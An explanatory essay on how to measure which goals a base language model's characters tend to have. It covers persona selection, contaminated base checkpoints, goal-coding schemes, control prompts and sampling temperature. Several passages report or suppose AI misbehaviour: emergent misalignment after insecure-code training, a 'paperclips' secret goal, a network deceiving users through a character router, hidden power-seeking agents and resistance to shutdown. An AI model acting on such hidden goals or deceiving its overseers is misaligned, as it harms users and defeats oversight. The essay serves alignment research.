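# What goals a base language model's characters tend to have, and how to measure them

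## Base models, characters and goals

A base model is a language model that has gone through pretraining and no further training. In pretraining, a developer takes a neural network and a very large collection of books, news articles, code and web pages, and adjusts the network until it predicts well how any passage in the collection continues. A base model is not yet a chatbot, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with five more questions, since the web has many lists of questions.

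A base model will also continue a story, and the characters in its continuations want things such as a promotion, revenge or a quiet life. Some of these goals appear far more often than others. AI companies build their assistants from base models, and several researchers argue that an assistant's goals come from the same range of characters. If they are right, it is useful to know which kinds of characters a base model produces and how often.

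### Predicting the next token

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To get a story out of it, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole string is the product of the steps, where the bar means "given":

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

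Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities is awkward, so researchers usually work with the log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token or a string. If a model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.1, the pair has a probability of 0.05. The tokens' log-probabilities, using natural logarithms, are −0.69 and −2.30, which add up to about −3.00. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the text. Pretraining repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to raise the log-probability of the tokens that actually came next.

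Characters appear in a base model's output because people wrote most of its training text, and much of that text is about people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, give an example in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) from the base model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months. In the model's completion, David puts his own ambitions first and gives her such a lukewarm reference that she has little chance of getting the job.

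To assign that ending a high probability, a model needs some way to track David's ambition, Linda's ignorance of it, and the fact that a weak reference can do harm while looking like a favour. A model that tracked only which words tend to follow "reference" would have no basis for rating "lukewarm" as more likely than "glowing". The same applies to continuing a speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum.

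*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict both ways of writing. A model that has inferred the persona from a speaker's first page will predict the second more easily.

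### The model, the character and the assistant

The model is the network, and a character is any person, fictional figure or AI whose words or acts the model is predicting. Some authors call a character a "persona" or "simulacrum". Most of the confusion in this subject starts when people treat a character's goal as the model's, going from "David wants the job" to "the model wants the job". The same network produces both David and Linda, whose goals conflict, and it would produce a third candidate who beats them both if the text made that the likely continuation. Marks and colleagues therefore think it sensible to talk about a character's beliefs and goals, but are much more doubtful about talking that way about the network.

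The writer janus popularized this distinction in 2022 under the name "simulator", comparing the network to the laws of physics and the characters to the things that move according to those laws. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that the network spreads its predictions unevenly over many possible characters. Measuring the characters' goals depends on this unevenness.

A goal is an outcome that a character is shown trying to bring about, such as David getting the job. A value is a broader standard by which a character ranks outcomes, such as achievement or care for others. The prior over goals is the share of probability that a base model gives each goal, for a stated set of prompts, before any feedback training. The definition includes the prompts because a model will give goals different probabilities after the first page of a heist novel than after the start of a wedding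 speech, and neither set of probabilities is the "real" one.

The assistant that people talk to is also a character. *The Persona Selection Model* describes how to get a crude assistant from a base model with no further training, by writing the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model continue the Assistant's turn. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021, placing fourteen sample conversations before the dialogue. The Assistant was helpful in all of them, so another helpful reply was the most likely continuation.

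Developers want something more robust than that, so they use post-training, which covers all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant. Much of this is feedback training, which raises the probability of outputs that people, or a model used in their place, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* explains, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices to predict what people will prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that score well. The method relies on most people finding it easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one.

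If a developer trains a language model hard enough to maximize a reward model's score, the language model will drift towards whatever odd text the reward model overrates. A common safeguard is the KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting distribution. For a single output, the penalty is a fixed coefficient times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. In a made-up example with a coefficient of 0.1, raising a reply's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14 points of reward. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.1 × ln 4,000, or about 0.83. The penalty for making a reply common is therefore much smaller if the reply was already fairly likely under the base model.

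In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat both prompting and feedback training as ways to condition the pretrained distribution, that is, to get what follows if some condition holds. A prompt sets the condition through text, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty sets it through rewards. They are less sure about the reinforcement learning case, and write that prediction may not be the best framework for a model after RLHF.

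### Post-training as a choice among characters

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues named but do not claim to have invented, uses this to explain where an assistant's traits come from. *The Persona Selection Model* gives a formal version, in which pretraining teaches the network a distribution over characters, and with it a set of hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then acts as evidence, so if the Assistant gives reply y to request x, hypotheses under which it would say y gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can shift the character further. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarises the claim that RLHF leaves the repertoire of characters in place and moves the weight towards the helpful assistant.

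Evidence from models' internal activity makes it unlikely that post-training builds the Assistant from nothing. Lu and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues review, found a direction in the internal activity of assistant models that tracks how assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect emotional content from a base model's internal states as accurately as from those of the version trained to follow instructions. Neither result concerns goals, though, and a network could get all its representations of characters from pretraining and still learn new goals afterwards.

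The most debated evidence concerns how training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior elsewhere. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. In a related experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. According to the persona selection model, the training examples were evidence about what sort of character the network was predicting, and its other answers were the ones that character would give.

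One reader, in the discussion under *The Persona Selection Model*, was unimpressed. Most people who write insecure code are badly taught and perfectly decent, so if the model had stayed decent, the theory would have taken credit for that too. An author of the post answered that the vulnerabilities in the training data look planted, and that the thing to check is whether malice became commoner than before, not whether it became the norm. An invented example shows what the two were disagreeing about. Suppose a network starts with three hypotheses about the Assistant and then sees it produce one piece of insecure code:

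| The Assistant is | Share before | Chance that it writes this code | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| careful | 79% | 1% | 8% |
| careless | 20% | 40% | 83% |
| malicious | 1% | 80% | 8% |

(Each share after is the share before times the chance, divided by the sum of the three products, which is 0.0959.) Carelessness is still by far the best explanation, as the reader says, though the author is right that malice has become eight times as likely. But the answer depends entirely on the middle columns, which nobody wrote down before the experiment. If the updating is taken literally, malice overtakes carelessness after five such examples, yet the author noted that broadly malicious behaviour stays quite rare in models trained this way. So either the chances in the table are wrong or the networks don't update exactly as Bayes' theorem prescribes. The reader's wider complaint, that the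 theory has explained old results and made few surprising predictions, seems fair, although the reader conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away. Measuring the prior would at least make it possible to fill in the first column before the experiment.

### The argument from training frequency

Three years before that exchange, the forum post *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* (2023) drew a hopeful conclusion from the same picture. It starts from alignment researcher John Wentworth's idea that an AI that learns to predict the world will form a concept of human values, and that its builders might manage to make that concept its target without a major breakthrough. Wentworth gave this a 10% chance of working. One problem, which the post tries to answer, is that he imagined a reasoner outside the predictive model choosing a target from it. Such a reasoner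 could choose "trees" as easily as "human values", since trees are at least as natural a concept.

1. The first artificial general intelligence will probably be built on a large language model.
2. In such a system no separate reasoner exists. The reasoning happens when the model predicts what some character would think or do.
3. A base model can produce characters with many different goals, but not with equal likelihood. How likely a character is to have some property depends on how often the agents behind the training text had it.
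4. That text contains a great many agents who act on human values and almost none who want to maximise the number of trees.
5. Feedback training picks a character out of this supply, so it is much likelier to land on one with human values than on a tree maximiser.

The author raised the estimate from 10% to about 30% on the strength of this, and added that nobody should rely on it.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which has some support. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of badly behaved AIs to pretraining data and got a worse-behaved assistant, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect. So frequency matters, but the same result suggests that the post's count covers the wrong population. An assistant learns early in post-training that it is an AI, and the AIs of fiction include HAL 9000 and the Terminator.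 When Anthropic's researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a line of private thought about a secret goal, and left the goal blank, the model filled in "making paperclips". Almost no human has wanted that, but it is a stock example in stories and essays about AI takeover. The relevant frequency is how often a goal occurs among characters like the one in the prompt, and the training text as a whole is a poor guide to that.

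The fourth step is true but proves less than it seems to, because David acts on human values too. Ambition, resentment and the love of power are common in human writing, and Marks and colleagues expect that if assistants become dangerous, it will be through familiar traits like these. Comparing human-like characters with tree maximisers is therefore less useful than comparing characters who care about other people with characters who mostly care about themselves, and intuition about what the internet contains gives little help with the second comparison. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a further doubt. It accepts for the sake of argument that an assistant has human-like values now, but denies that they would develop as a human's would if the system became far more intelligent than people.

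The 2023 post treats how common each goal is among a base model's characters as an open empirical question, and proposes two tests. The easy one is to prompt the model with a text about a character who might have any of several goals, and count how often the completions show each. The harder one is to give the model feedback consistent with different values and see which values it has after mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few likely answers.

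### Goals that no character has

Both tests look at characters, but the main objection to the whole argument is that the danger might come from the network behind them. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* raises this objection itself, arguing that if the network became an agent, its values would have formed under a reward for predicting human text and need not resemble anything a human or a human character has ever wanted. The author would be surprised if that happened, but gives no argument against it.

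Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the network has goals of its own, apart from those of its characters. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, in which the network plays the Assistant because doing so serves its own aims, and might one day stop. At the other end, the network is like an operating system or a neutral simulation engine. It runs the characters, and any goals that appear in the output belong to them. In between, post-training might build a small router that selects which character to play. Suppose a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and a developer trains it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be truthful, but the system as a whole would be deceiving its users, because it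 can also play Alice, who does know about them.

Other possibilities are closer to human psychology. There may be a second character who plays the Assistant and sometimes changes the role to serve their own goals. Or the network may be predicting a whole story in which a helpful assistant goes bad late in the plot, because that is how such stories go. We could not predict that change from the Assistant's own goals.

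The most interesting evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers wrote a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin lands heads and one it strongly dislikes if the coin lands tails. They stopped the text just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. In one version, heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a plan for poisoning a city's water, and the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The bias towards the preferred task persisted across 50 variants. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

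After post-training, the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing, which should not happen if the network only predicts characters. Proponents of the shoggoth view can say that the network has adopted the preferences as its own, while proponents of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. The base model's even split is only mildly reassuring, because the tasks were chosen for what Claude likes, and a base model with some other aim would have no reason to care about them.

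Marks and colleagues do not think the existing evidence decides between these views, and they expect that much heavier post-training could allow for goals that belong to no character. They point out that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning from a random start, without human examples and so without characters to borrow from. But a network that can already simulate goal-directed people can easily meet its training objective by doing so, and training tends to reuse existing abilities. In the discussion of the post, one reader held that the Assistant accounts for nearly all the agency in present systems. Another attributed to the Assistant the goals that appear at a later stage of training imagined in *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop. That reader found the term somewhat misleading there, because heavy reinforcement learning would by then be breaking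 down the distinction between the Assistant and the network.

Measuring characters' goals cannot show whether an assistant's goals are those of a character. Hubinger and colleagues say a pretrained network might be, among other things, a predictive model of the world or a deceptive agent trying to gain power. Suppose the agent predicts text faithfully for as long as that suits it. During that time, it gives every continuation the same probability as the predictive model does, so any count of characters' goals is the same for both. A prior over characters' goals can show what an assistant is likely to want if its goals are those of a character. Testing that condition takes evidence from inside the network or from situations where the predictive model and the agent would behave differently.

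## Choosing the model, the characters and the categories

Because a base model's prior over goals depends on the prompts, the share of a goal such as power has no value until someone has chosen a set of prompts. Once they have, the estimate is

P(g) = Σₓ w(x) P(g | x)

Here g is a goal from a chosen list and x is a prompt from a chosen set. P(g | x) is the probability that the character pursues g when the model continues x. The weight w(x) is how much prompt x counts towards the total. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Σₓ means adding up the products over all the prompts. For the shares to add up to 100%, the researcher must give each continuation exactly one entry from the list, so the list needs an entry for "none or unclear" and the researcher needs a rule for characters who want two things.

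Suppose a researcher uses two kinds of prompt, openings of biographies and openings of thrillers. All the numbers here are invented:

| Goal | Biographies | Thrillers | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 50:50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Care for others | 70% | 40% | 64% | 55% |
| Self-advancement | 25% | 30% | 26% | 27.5% |
| Power over others | 5% | 30% | 10% | 17.5% |

For power over others, the first total is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, and the second is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. The goal's share rises by three-quarters even though the model hasn't changed. The researcher could report any share from 5% to 30% by choosing the weights. Some conclusions hold under every weighting. For example, care for others always ranks first because it ranks first in both genres. It helps to publish the share for each kind of prompt so that readers can apply their own weights.

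The right weights depend on the question. Someone studying assistants should give most weight to prompts about AIs and helpers, while someone studying fiction shouldn't. Starting from an empty prompt uses the developer's weights, since the developer chose the mix of documents that the model then produces. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly published model, describes giving science and software pages far more than their share of the web and repeating the best-rated pages up to seven times. Many of those pages have no characters.

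Even for one prompt, P(g | x) covers many possible people. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe human conversation, which a base model learns to predict, as a mixture:

p*(u | c) = ∫ p*(u | c, z) p*(z | c) dz

In this formula u is the next thing someone says, c is the conversation so far, and z is the speaker's hidden state, which includes emotions, beliefs and goals. Generating u means drawing a speaker who fits the conversation, then drawing something that speaker would say. The integral sums over a continuous range of speakers, just as Σ sums over a list of prompts. A base model would match this mixture only if its training data were representative and its training had fully converged. On this view P(g | x) is the share of the people who fit the prompt that have goal g. But z isn't labeled in the training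 data, so a researcher has to infer it from what the characters say and do.

### Is the checkpoint really a base model?

A checkpoint is a copy of a network saved during training. Many checkpoints published as "base" have already been trained on examples of an assistant at work. Much of that training happens in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers use a smaller, better mix of data and make gradually smaller adjustments to the network.

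*Olmo 3* lists everything in its midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens. Instruction data make up about 6% of the mix, with 1.1% from Tulu 3 (sample requests and good replies made for post-training) and 5% from Flan (older language tasks reworded as instructions). Synthetic question-and-answer sets add about 14%, and "thinking traces", in which a model reasons its way to an answer, add about 8%. The developers included the instructions and traces to prepare the model for post-training. They joined the messages in each Tulu 3 conversation with blank lines instead of the special markers that chat models use, so a researcher who only checks whether the checkpoint recognises those markers could miss this data. The selection of ordinary web pages also favours chatbot-like text, because the program that rated their quality was trained on good examples that included two collections of chatbot conversations.

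Other base models have been trained in similar ways, but Olmo 3's developers disclose more about the training. The midtraining data for its predecessor, OLMo 2, included 17 billion tokens of Flan, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens for pretraining, some of them as questions and answers or as instructions. *K2-V2* (2025) calls its approach to synthetic data in pretraining conservative, but the data include roughly 950 billion words of question-and-answer pairs written by an assistant model, in a run of about 12 trillion tokens. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes midtraining a programming model on long records of an AI agent using software tools, so that model's training data contain a great deal of one particular AI character.

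Developers also remove some text from pretraining data. In the discussion under the forum post *Base LLMs refuse too*, one reader quotes the developers of Google's Gemma 2 as saying they filtered their data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". This presumably removed some villains' lines.

Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* states that most "base" releases were trained on some instruction data. The company therefore also released TrueBase, a checkpoint taken after 10 trillion tokens, before any instruction data and before the final reduction in the learning rate. TrueBase is one of the better choices for this purpose, though it isn't a pure record of human writing. The developers had more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, produced by various methods of rephrasing, for the full run of 17 trillion. If they used all of it, at least 1 trillion of those tokens must have gone into TrueBase,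 because only 7 trillion tokens of training came after it.

When a developer discloses less, a researcher can test the checkpoint. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 maths problems with no text around them. Another model judged whether each continuation answered the problem or carried on writing. The Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and they called it "nearly pure". They suspect that Qwen's developers trained on questions and answers joined together, but they couldn't confirm it. Many web pages set a problem and then solve it, so a model's answering rate is useful mainly for comparison with other models.

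A second test is to count chatbot phrases in the completions. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, searched the training data of two families of small models for "as an AI language model". The phrase never occurs in the Pile, the older dataset used to train the Pythia models. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, which closely resembles OLMo 2's pretraining data, and between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion in the instruction data for OLMo 2's post-training. If a base model's characters often use the phrase when nothing in the prompt suggests a chatbot, the model has probably trained on similar instruction data.

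Refusals are a poorer guide to contamination, because a base model can predict a refusal from the word "assistant" alone. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. Contamination doesn't seem to explain all of these refusals, since one of the three, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on data that predate ChatGPT and still refused about half. In the discussion, a participant reports that Pythia 12B refused 13% of the requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and 100% after an opening line about a helpful, polite assistant.

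Kang and colleagues provide a more general check, comparing how well a model predicts human replies with how well it predicts its own. The assistant versions predicted their own replies much better, while the base models predicted both almost equally well. One of those base models was Qwen2.5-7B, which Liu and colleagues had found answered every bare maths problem. Perhaps the question-and-answer data changed how the model continues a maths problem but had little effect on its conversations. That is a reason to test a checkpoint on the kind of text that will be used to measure goals.

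The most direct test is to run the same goal prompts on checkpoints from before and after midtraining and see whether the shares change. OLMo 2 allows this because its developers published checkpoints from both stages. If the shares change, the earlier checkpoint is better for questions about what a network learns from human writing, and the later one for questions about what post-training starts from, although a checkpoint that has trained on Tulu 3 is no longer strictly a base model.

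### Whose goals to count

Getting a base model to write as an AI is surprisingly hard. Šekrst asked checkpoints of OLMo 2 questions about inner life in five settings, including a bare question, a story about a chatbot and a report in the third person. A speaker claimed to be an AI in 765 of the base model's continuations, and 74% of those came from the story. The rate for the bare question was 0.8%. Pythia models continued "Are you conscious?" with human speakers, such as someone discussing meditation or an interviewee answering a reporter.

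A researcher who types "What do you want?" into a base model will mostly measure what people want. To measure AI characters, the prompt has to introduce one, usually in fiction, a news report or a transcript. Each of these formats comes with its own expectations about AIs, and Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that the portrayal of AIs in pretraining text can change how an assistant behaves. The researcher also has to check that the resulting character is an AI. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 assistant for a diary entry by a fictional AI, only 12 of 25 entries had anything to do with being an AI, and the rest described a human's day. Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may stay in role better.

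The main division among human characters is between real people and invented ones. Biographers choose people who did something notable, obituary writers emphasize people's good qualities, and court reporters describe people in legal trouble. Novelists have to give some character a motive for causing conflict. None of these sources gives a fair sample of humanity, but a base model can only learn from what people wrote.

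The role a prompt gives a character can determine the goals the model writes for them. If the prompt calls someone the villain, a completion about power mostly reflects the meaning of that word. One commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* makes the same point about job titles, expecting a base model to predict that a "henchman" will be much less scrupulous than an "assistant". A researcher can leave the role open, or use heroes and villains in known proportions and report their results separately. The choice of which characters to code also matters, because coding only the first character in each story will favour protagonists, whose goals readers are supposed to sympathise with.

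A character's name also suggests goals. "Napoleon" implies a whole set of them, and even an invented name suggests an age and a country. A generic label such as "the nurse" avoids this but suggests an occupation. Varying the names and jobs across prompts keeps any one of them from dominating the results.

Adding a few traits does not create a single person either. Kang and colleagues point out that a description such as "a 40-year-old nurse from Leeds" (an invented example) fits an enormous number of people, so two runs may give her incompatible ambitions without the model having made a mistake. A researcher estimating a prior over goals should measure that variety. To follow one character through several questions, a researcher should add each new fact to the prompt before asking the next question, or start with a long life story, which narrows the range of people much more than a list of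 traits does.

### Goals stated, pursued and approved

Even with the character fixed, there may be more than one goal to record. Suppose a model writes this (the passage is invented):

> Mayor Ellis told the meeting that she wanted only to save the hospital. That night she rang a developer and agreed to close the east wing if he paid for her campaign for governor. Only the porter, who sat up with the patients until morning, behaved decently.

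Ellis says she wants to save the hospital, but she acts to become governor. The narrator approves of looking after the patients, as the porter does, but not of Ellis's ambition or her speech. A rater will classify Ellis as a public servant if they count her statements, but as a careerist if they count her actions. A program that scores the passage's general moral tone might record care for others, although Ellis shows none.

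Under the earlier definition of a goal, the prior over goals should count what Ellis pursues. Her statement should still have its own column, because it matters if characters of some type often say one thing and do another, and counting only statements would make them look better than they are. Some prompts, such as a speech or an interview, produce only statements, so their results belong in a separate table.

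The narrator's approval matters for a different reason. A base model may write many power-hungry characters because its training data includes many stories in which they lose. Counting the characters can't settle whether an assistant would learn more from them or from the narrators' disapproval, but a researcher can't study that question without recording the approval.

### How to sort the goals

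The researcher then needs a list of goals. The main options sort Ellis as follows:

| Scheme | What she states | What she pursues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free coding | Saving the hospital | Becoming governor |
| Schwartz's ten values | Benevolence | Power |
| Agency or communion | Communion | Agency |
| Aligned or misaligned action | Aligned | Misaligned |

In free coding, people read the completions, describe each goal in their own words and then group the descriptions. Only this scheme lets them find goals nobody expected. But two teams will form different groups, and a team that forms its groups after seeing the results can shape them to suit its theory. A reasonable compromise is to code a trial batch freely, then fix the list of categories before coding the rest. Šekrst did something similar with her forty test items. She tried them on sample runs, froze them before the main study and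 kept even those that gave results she hadn't predicted.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that people in many cultures recognise: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. These categories are especially useful because researchers have measured them in people. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed 106 language models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on the same ten scales. They queried each model 150,000 times and kept the full distribution of its answers, because an average would hide too much. If half of a model's characters care only about power and the other half only about benevolence, the average can be the same as if every character cared mildly about both.

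But these are values, and inferring values from goals takes some guesswork. Ellis may want to be governor for the power, the achievement or a secure pension, and a short completion rarely makes clear which. The list also predates the need to classify the goals of an AI that makes paperclips or avoids being switched off.

Psychologists also use two broader categories, agency (mastery, status and getting ahead) and communion (closeness, care and getting along). Two categories need far fewer completions than ten, and coders will disagree less often, though they still disagree about someone who fights ruthlessly for custody of her children. The terms may also confuse readers, because "agentic" in AI research means pursuing goals persistently and planning ahead, which a devoted parent may do as much as a politician does.

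The last scheme is closest to what people worry about in AI systems. It sorts a character's actions by whether they serve or betray the people the character acts for, so it works only for characters who act for someone. An AI has users and a developer, and Ellis has voters, but a lone sailor trying to get home is neither aligned nor misaligned. The coding rules also have to cover an AI that refuses an order to hurt someone, which is misaligned if "aligned" means obedient but aligned if it means acting well. Unless the rules define the word, two researchers could agree on every fact in a story and still classify it differently.

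### Markers of agentic behaviour

For AI characters, we can also use the tests at the end of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, which look for what they call markers of agentic behaviour. One test asks a model what it would do if humans wanted to shut it down. Others ask whether it wants money, whether it wants to be larger, or what goal it would give another AI it was building. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to learn whether RLHF turns a predictor into an agent, but they noted that a pure predictor will show the same markers if the prompt leads it to predict an agent. They suggested comparing the model's results with people's. A model that is much more agentic than humans is probably not just predicting a human, though it could be predicting something else that is highly agentic.

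A critic commenting on their list of open problems was sceptical of all the markers, arguing that predicting what an agent would say is different from being one. If a network were secretly an agent, its text would depart from good prediction in ways that steered the world towards some goal. The sentence "I want money" doesn't do that, so it is weak evidence of agency, especially when a predictor would write it anyway.

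Hubinger largely agreed. He replied that the markers mostly do not test whether a model is a predictor, although a difference between two training methods would still be informative. He said the markers do show how agentic the predicted thing is, which he thought was extremely important because a model that faithfully predicts a malign agent could also be dangerous.

The critic seems right about the network, but Hubinger seems right about the characters, so the markers suit a study of characters' goals. They need some adapting for a base model, because Hubinger and colleagues address their questions to "the model", and a base model will usually treat "Do you want money?" as a question to some human. The prompt should instead put an AI character in a situation where it can accept money or resist being shut down, and the researcher should record what it does.

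Money, computing power and survival are also useful for almost any purpose. An AI character who wants money to build a clinic shows the same marker as one who wants it to bribe a general. Coders should therefore record the means and the final goal separately, and mark the goal "unclear" if the story never reveals it.

### How a prompt suggests its own answer

Genre is the most obvious way for a prompt to suggest a goal, but single words can do it too. The remedy is a control prompt that changes the suspect feature and as little else as possible. In these invented pairs, the researcher would use the same sampling settings for both prompts and count the same goals:

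| Prompt | What it suggests | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The body was still warm when Mara reached the safe. | A thriller, so greed or a cover-up | The coffee was still warm when Mara reached the safe. |
| Friends remember Mara as someone who always | An obituary, so kindness | Colleagues describe Mara as someone who often |
| Mara, the villain of the story, decided to | Harm or domination | Mara, a character in the story, decided to |
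| Mara had always dreamed of | A large personal ambition | The next morning, Mara started |
| Mara told the voters that her aim was to | A respectable statement | Once elected, Mara spent her first month trying to |
| The AI, which its makers called Overlord, began to | Rebellion | The AI, which its makers called Model 4, began to |

The size of the effect is the difference between the two shares. If power over others accounts for 30% of completions after the warm body and 12% after the warm coffee, then 18 of the 30 points come from that one word. The control is not neutral, because a safe still suggests money and "Model 4" still suggests a laboratory. Further pairs can test those features, but no prompt is free of associations.

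Wording can also change results without suggesting any particular answer. Zhang and colleagues treat the values a model expresses as a joint product of its parameters, the prompt and any reasoning before the answer. Šekrst found that the finished OLMo 2 assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When she asked for one word and no hedging, the denials fell to 15 and it claimed to be conscious 9 times, though nothing in the request favoured a yes. Base models may be more or less sensitive to wording than this small assistant, but it is still risky to base an estimate on a single wording. It is safer to write each prompt in several ways and report the range. If the share of characters who want power over others varies from 8% to 20% across five wordings of the same thriller opening, a gap of 5 points between thrillers and westerns probably means nothing.

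## Sampling completions and counting goals

The easier test in *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default*, the one that needs only prompting, takes five steps.

1. Write openings in which the character could plausibly want several different things.
2. Have the base model continue each opening many times.
3. Label the goal that the character pursues in each completion, following written rules.
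4. Count the labels, both overall and for each opening.
5. Estimate how far the shares could be off.

Counting goals is easy. Most mistakes come from openings that suggest a goal, poorly chosen sampling settings, and careless labelling. A researcher who avoids all of these can still report error bars that are far too narrow.

### Openings that leave the goal undecided

This invented opening does the job:

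> The letter came on a Tuesday. Ines's uncle had left her the ferry company, with its debts, its eleven employees and the only boat to the island. She read the letter twice, put on her coat and

Ines could be going to reassure the employees, to find a buyer, or to raise the fares on people who have no other way home. A different second sentence gives the answer away:

> The letter came on a Tuesday. At last Ines had the ferry company, and everyone who had laughed at her would need her permission to leave the island. She read the letter twice, put on her coat and

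Completions of this version mostly show whether the model has understood the second sentence.

Researchers should check the openings before any sampling, by asking a few people whether each goal on the list would make sense as a continuation. They then keep every opening that passes, whatever completions the model gives. Dropping openings because one goal appears in nearly all the completions would bias the result. If Ines looks after her employees in 95% of completions, the reason may be that the model's characters are mostly kind, and dropping such openings would make the goals look more equally common than they are.

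Existing text is another source of openings. *BOLD* (2021), a dataset for measuring social bias in completions, has 23,679 prompts taken from the beginnings of Wikipedia articles. A researcher studying goals could draw openings at random from a collection of short stories. Some would lean towards a particular goal, but only as often as openings in the whole collection do. Readers would also know what population the result describes. The researcher should leave out famous stories, since the model may continue them from memory.

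### Sampling the model's own distribution

To pick the next token, a program first transforms the model's probabilities and then draws a token from the result. Aboulalaâ (2026) treats these steps separately in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. For this measurement we want to skip the transformation, because the model's original probabilities define the prior over goals.

The most common transformation is temperature. With temperature T, the new probability of token t is

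P_T(t) = P(t)^(1/T) / Σₛ P(s)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures make likely tokens likelier and rare ones rarer, and at T = 0 the program always takes the likeliest token. Temperatures above 1 inflate the rare ones.

Two other settings, top-k and top-p, remove less probable tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, 2026). The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

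Suppose that the next word settles what a character wants, and that the model gives the three possible words 60%, 30% and 10%. These invented figures show what each setting does:

| Setting | Care for others | Self-advancement | Power over others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 1, nothing deleted | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
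| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 67% | 33% | 0% |

A temperature of 0.7 halves the share of the goal of power over others, and either kind of deletion removes that goal completely. In a real story the goal emerges over many tokens, and the program applies the same transformation to each one, so the total distortion is hard to predict.

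In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) warns against lowering the temperature to get less noisy results, because doing so can bias the average score. He imagines true-or-false questions where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1. The average score is 67% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question with a probability above one half right and the rest wrong, and the average rises to 75%.

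Researchers who measured social bias by sampling completions ran into this problem early. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues found in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) that the practice tends to give contradictory results when the prompts, metrics or sampling settings change. According to *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022), they even reported that sampling temperature may reverse the direction of a bias.

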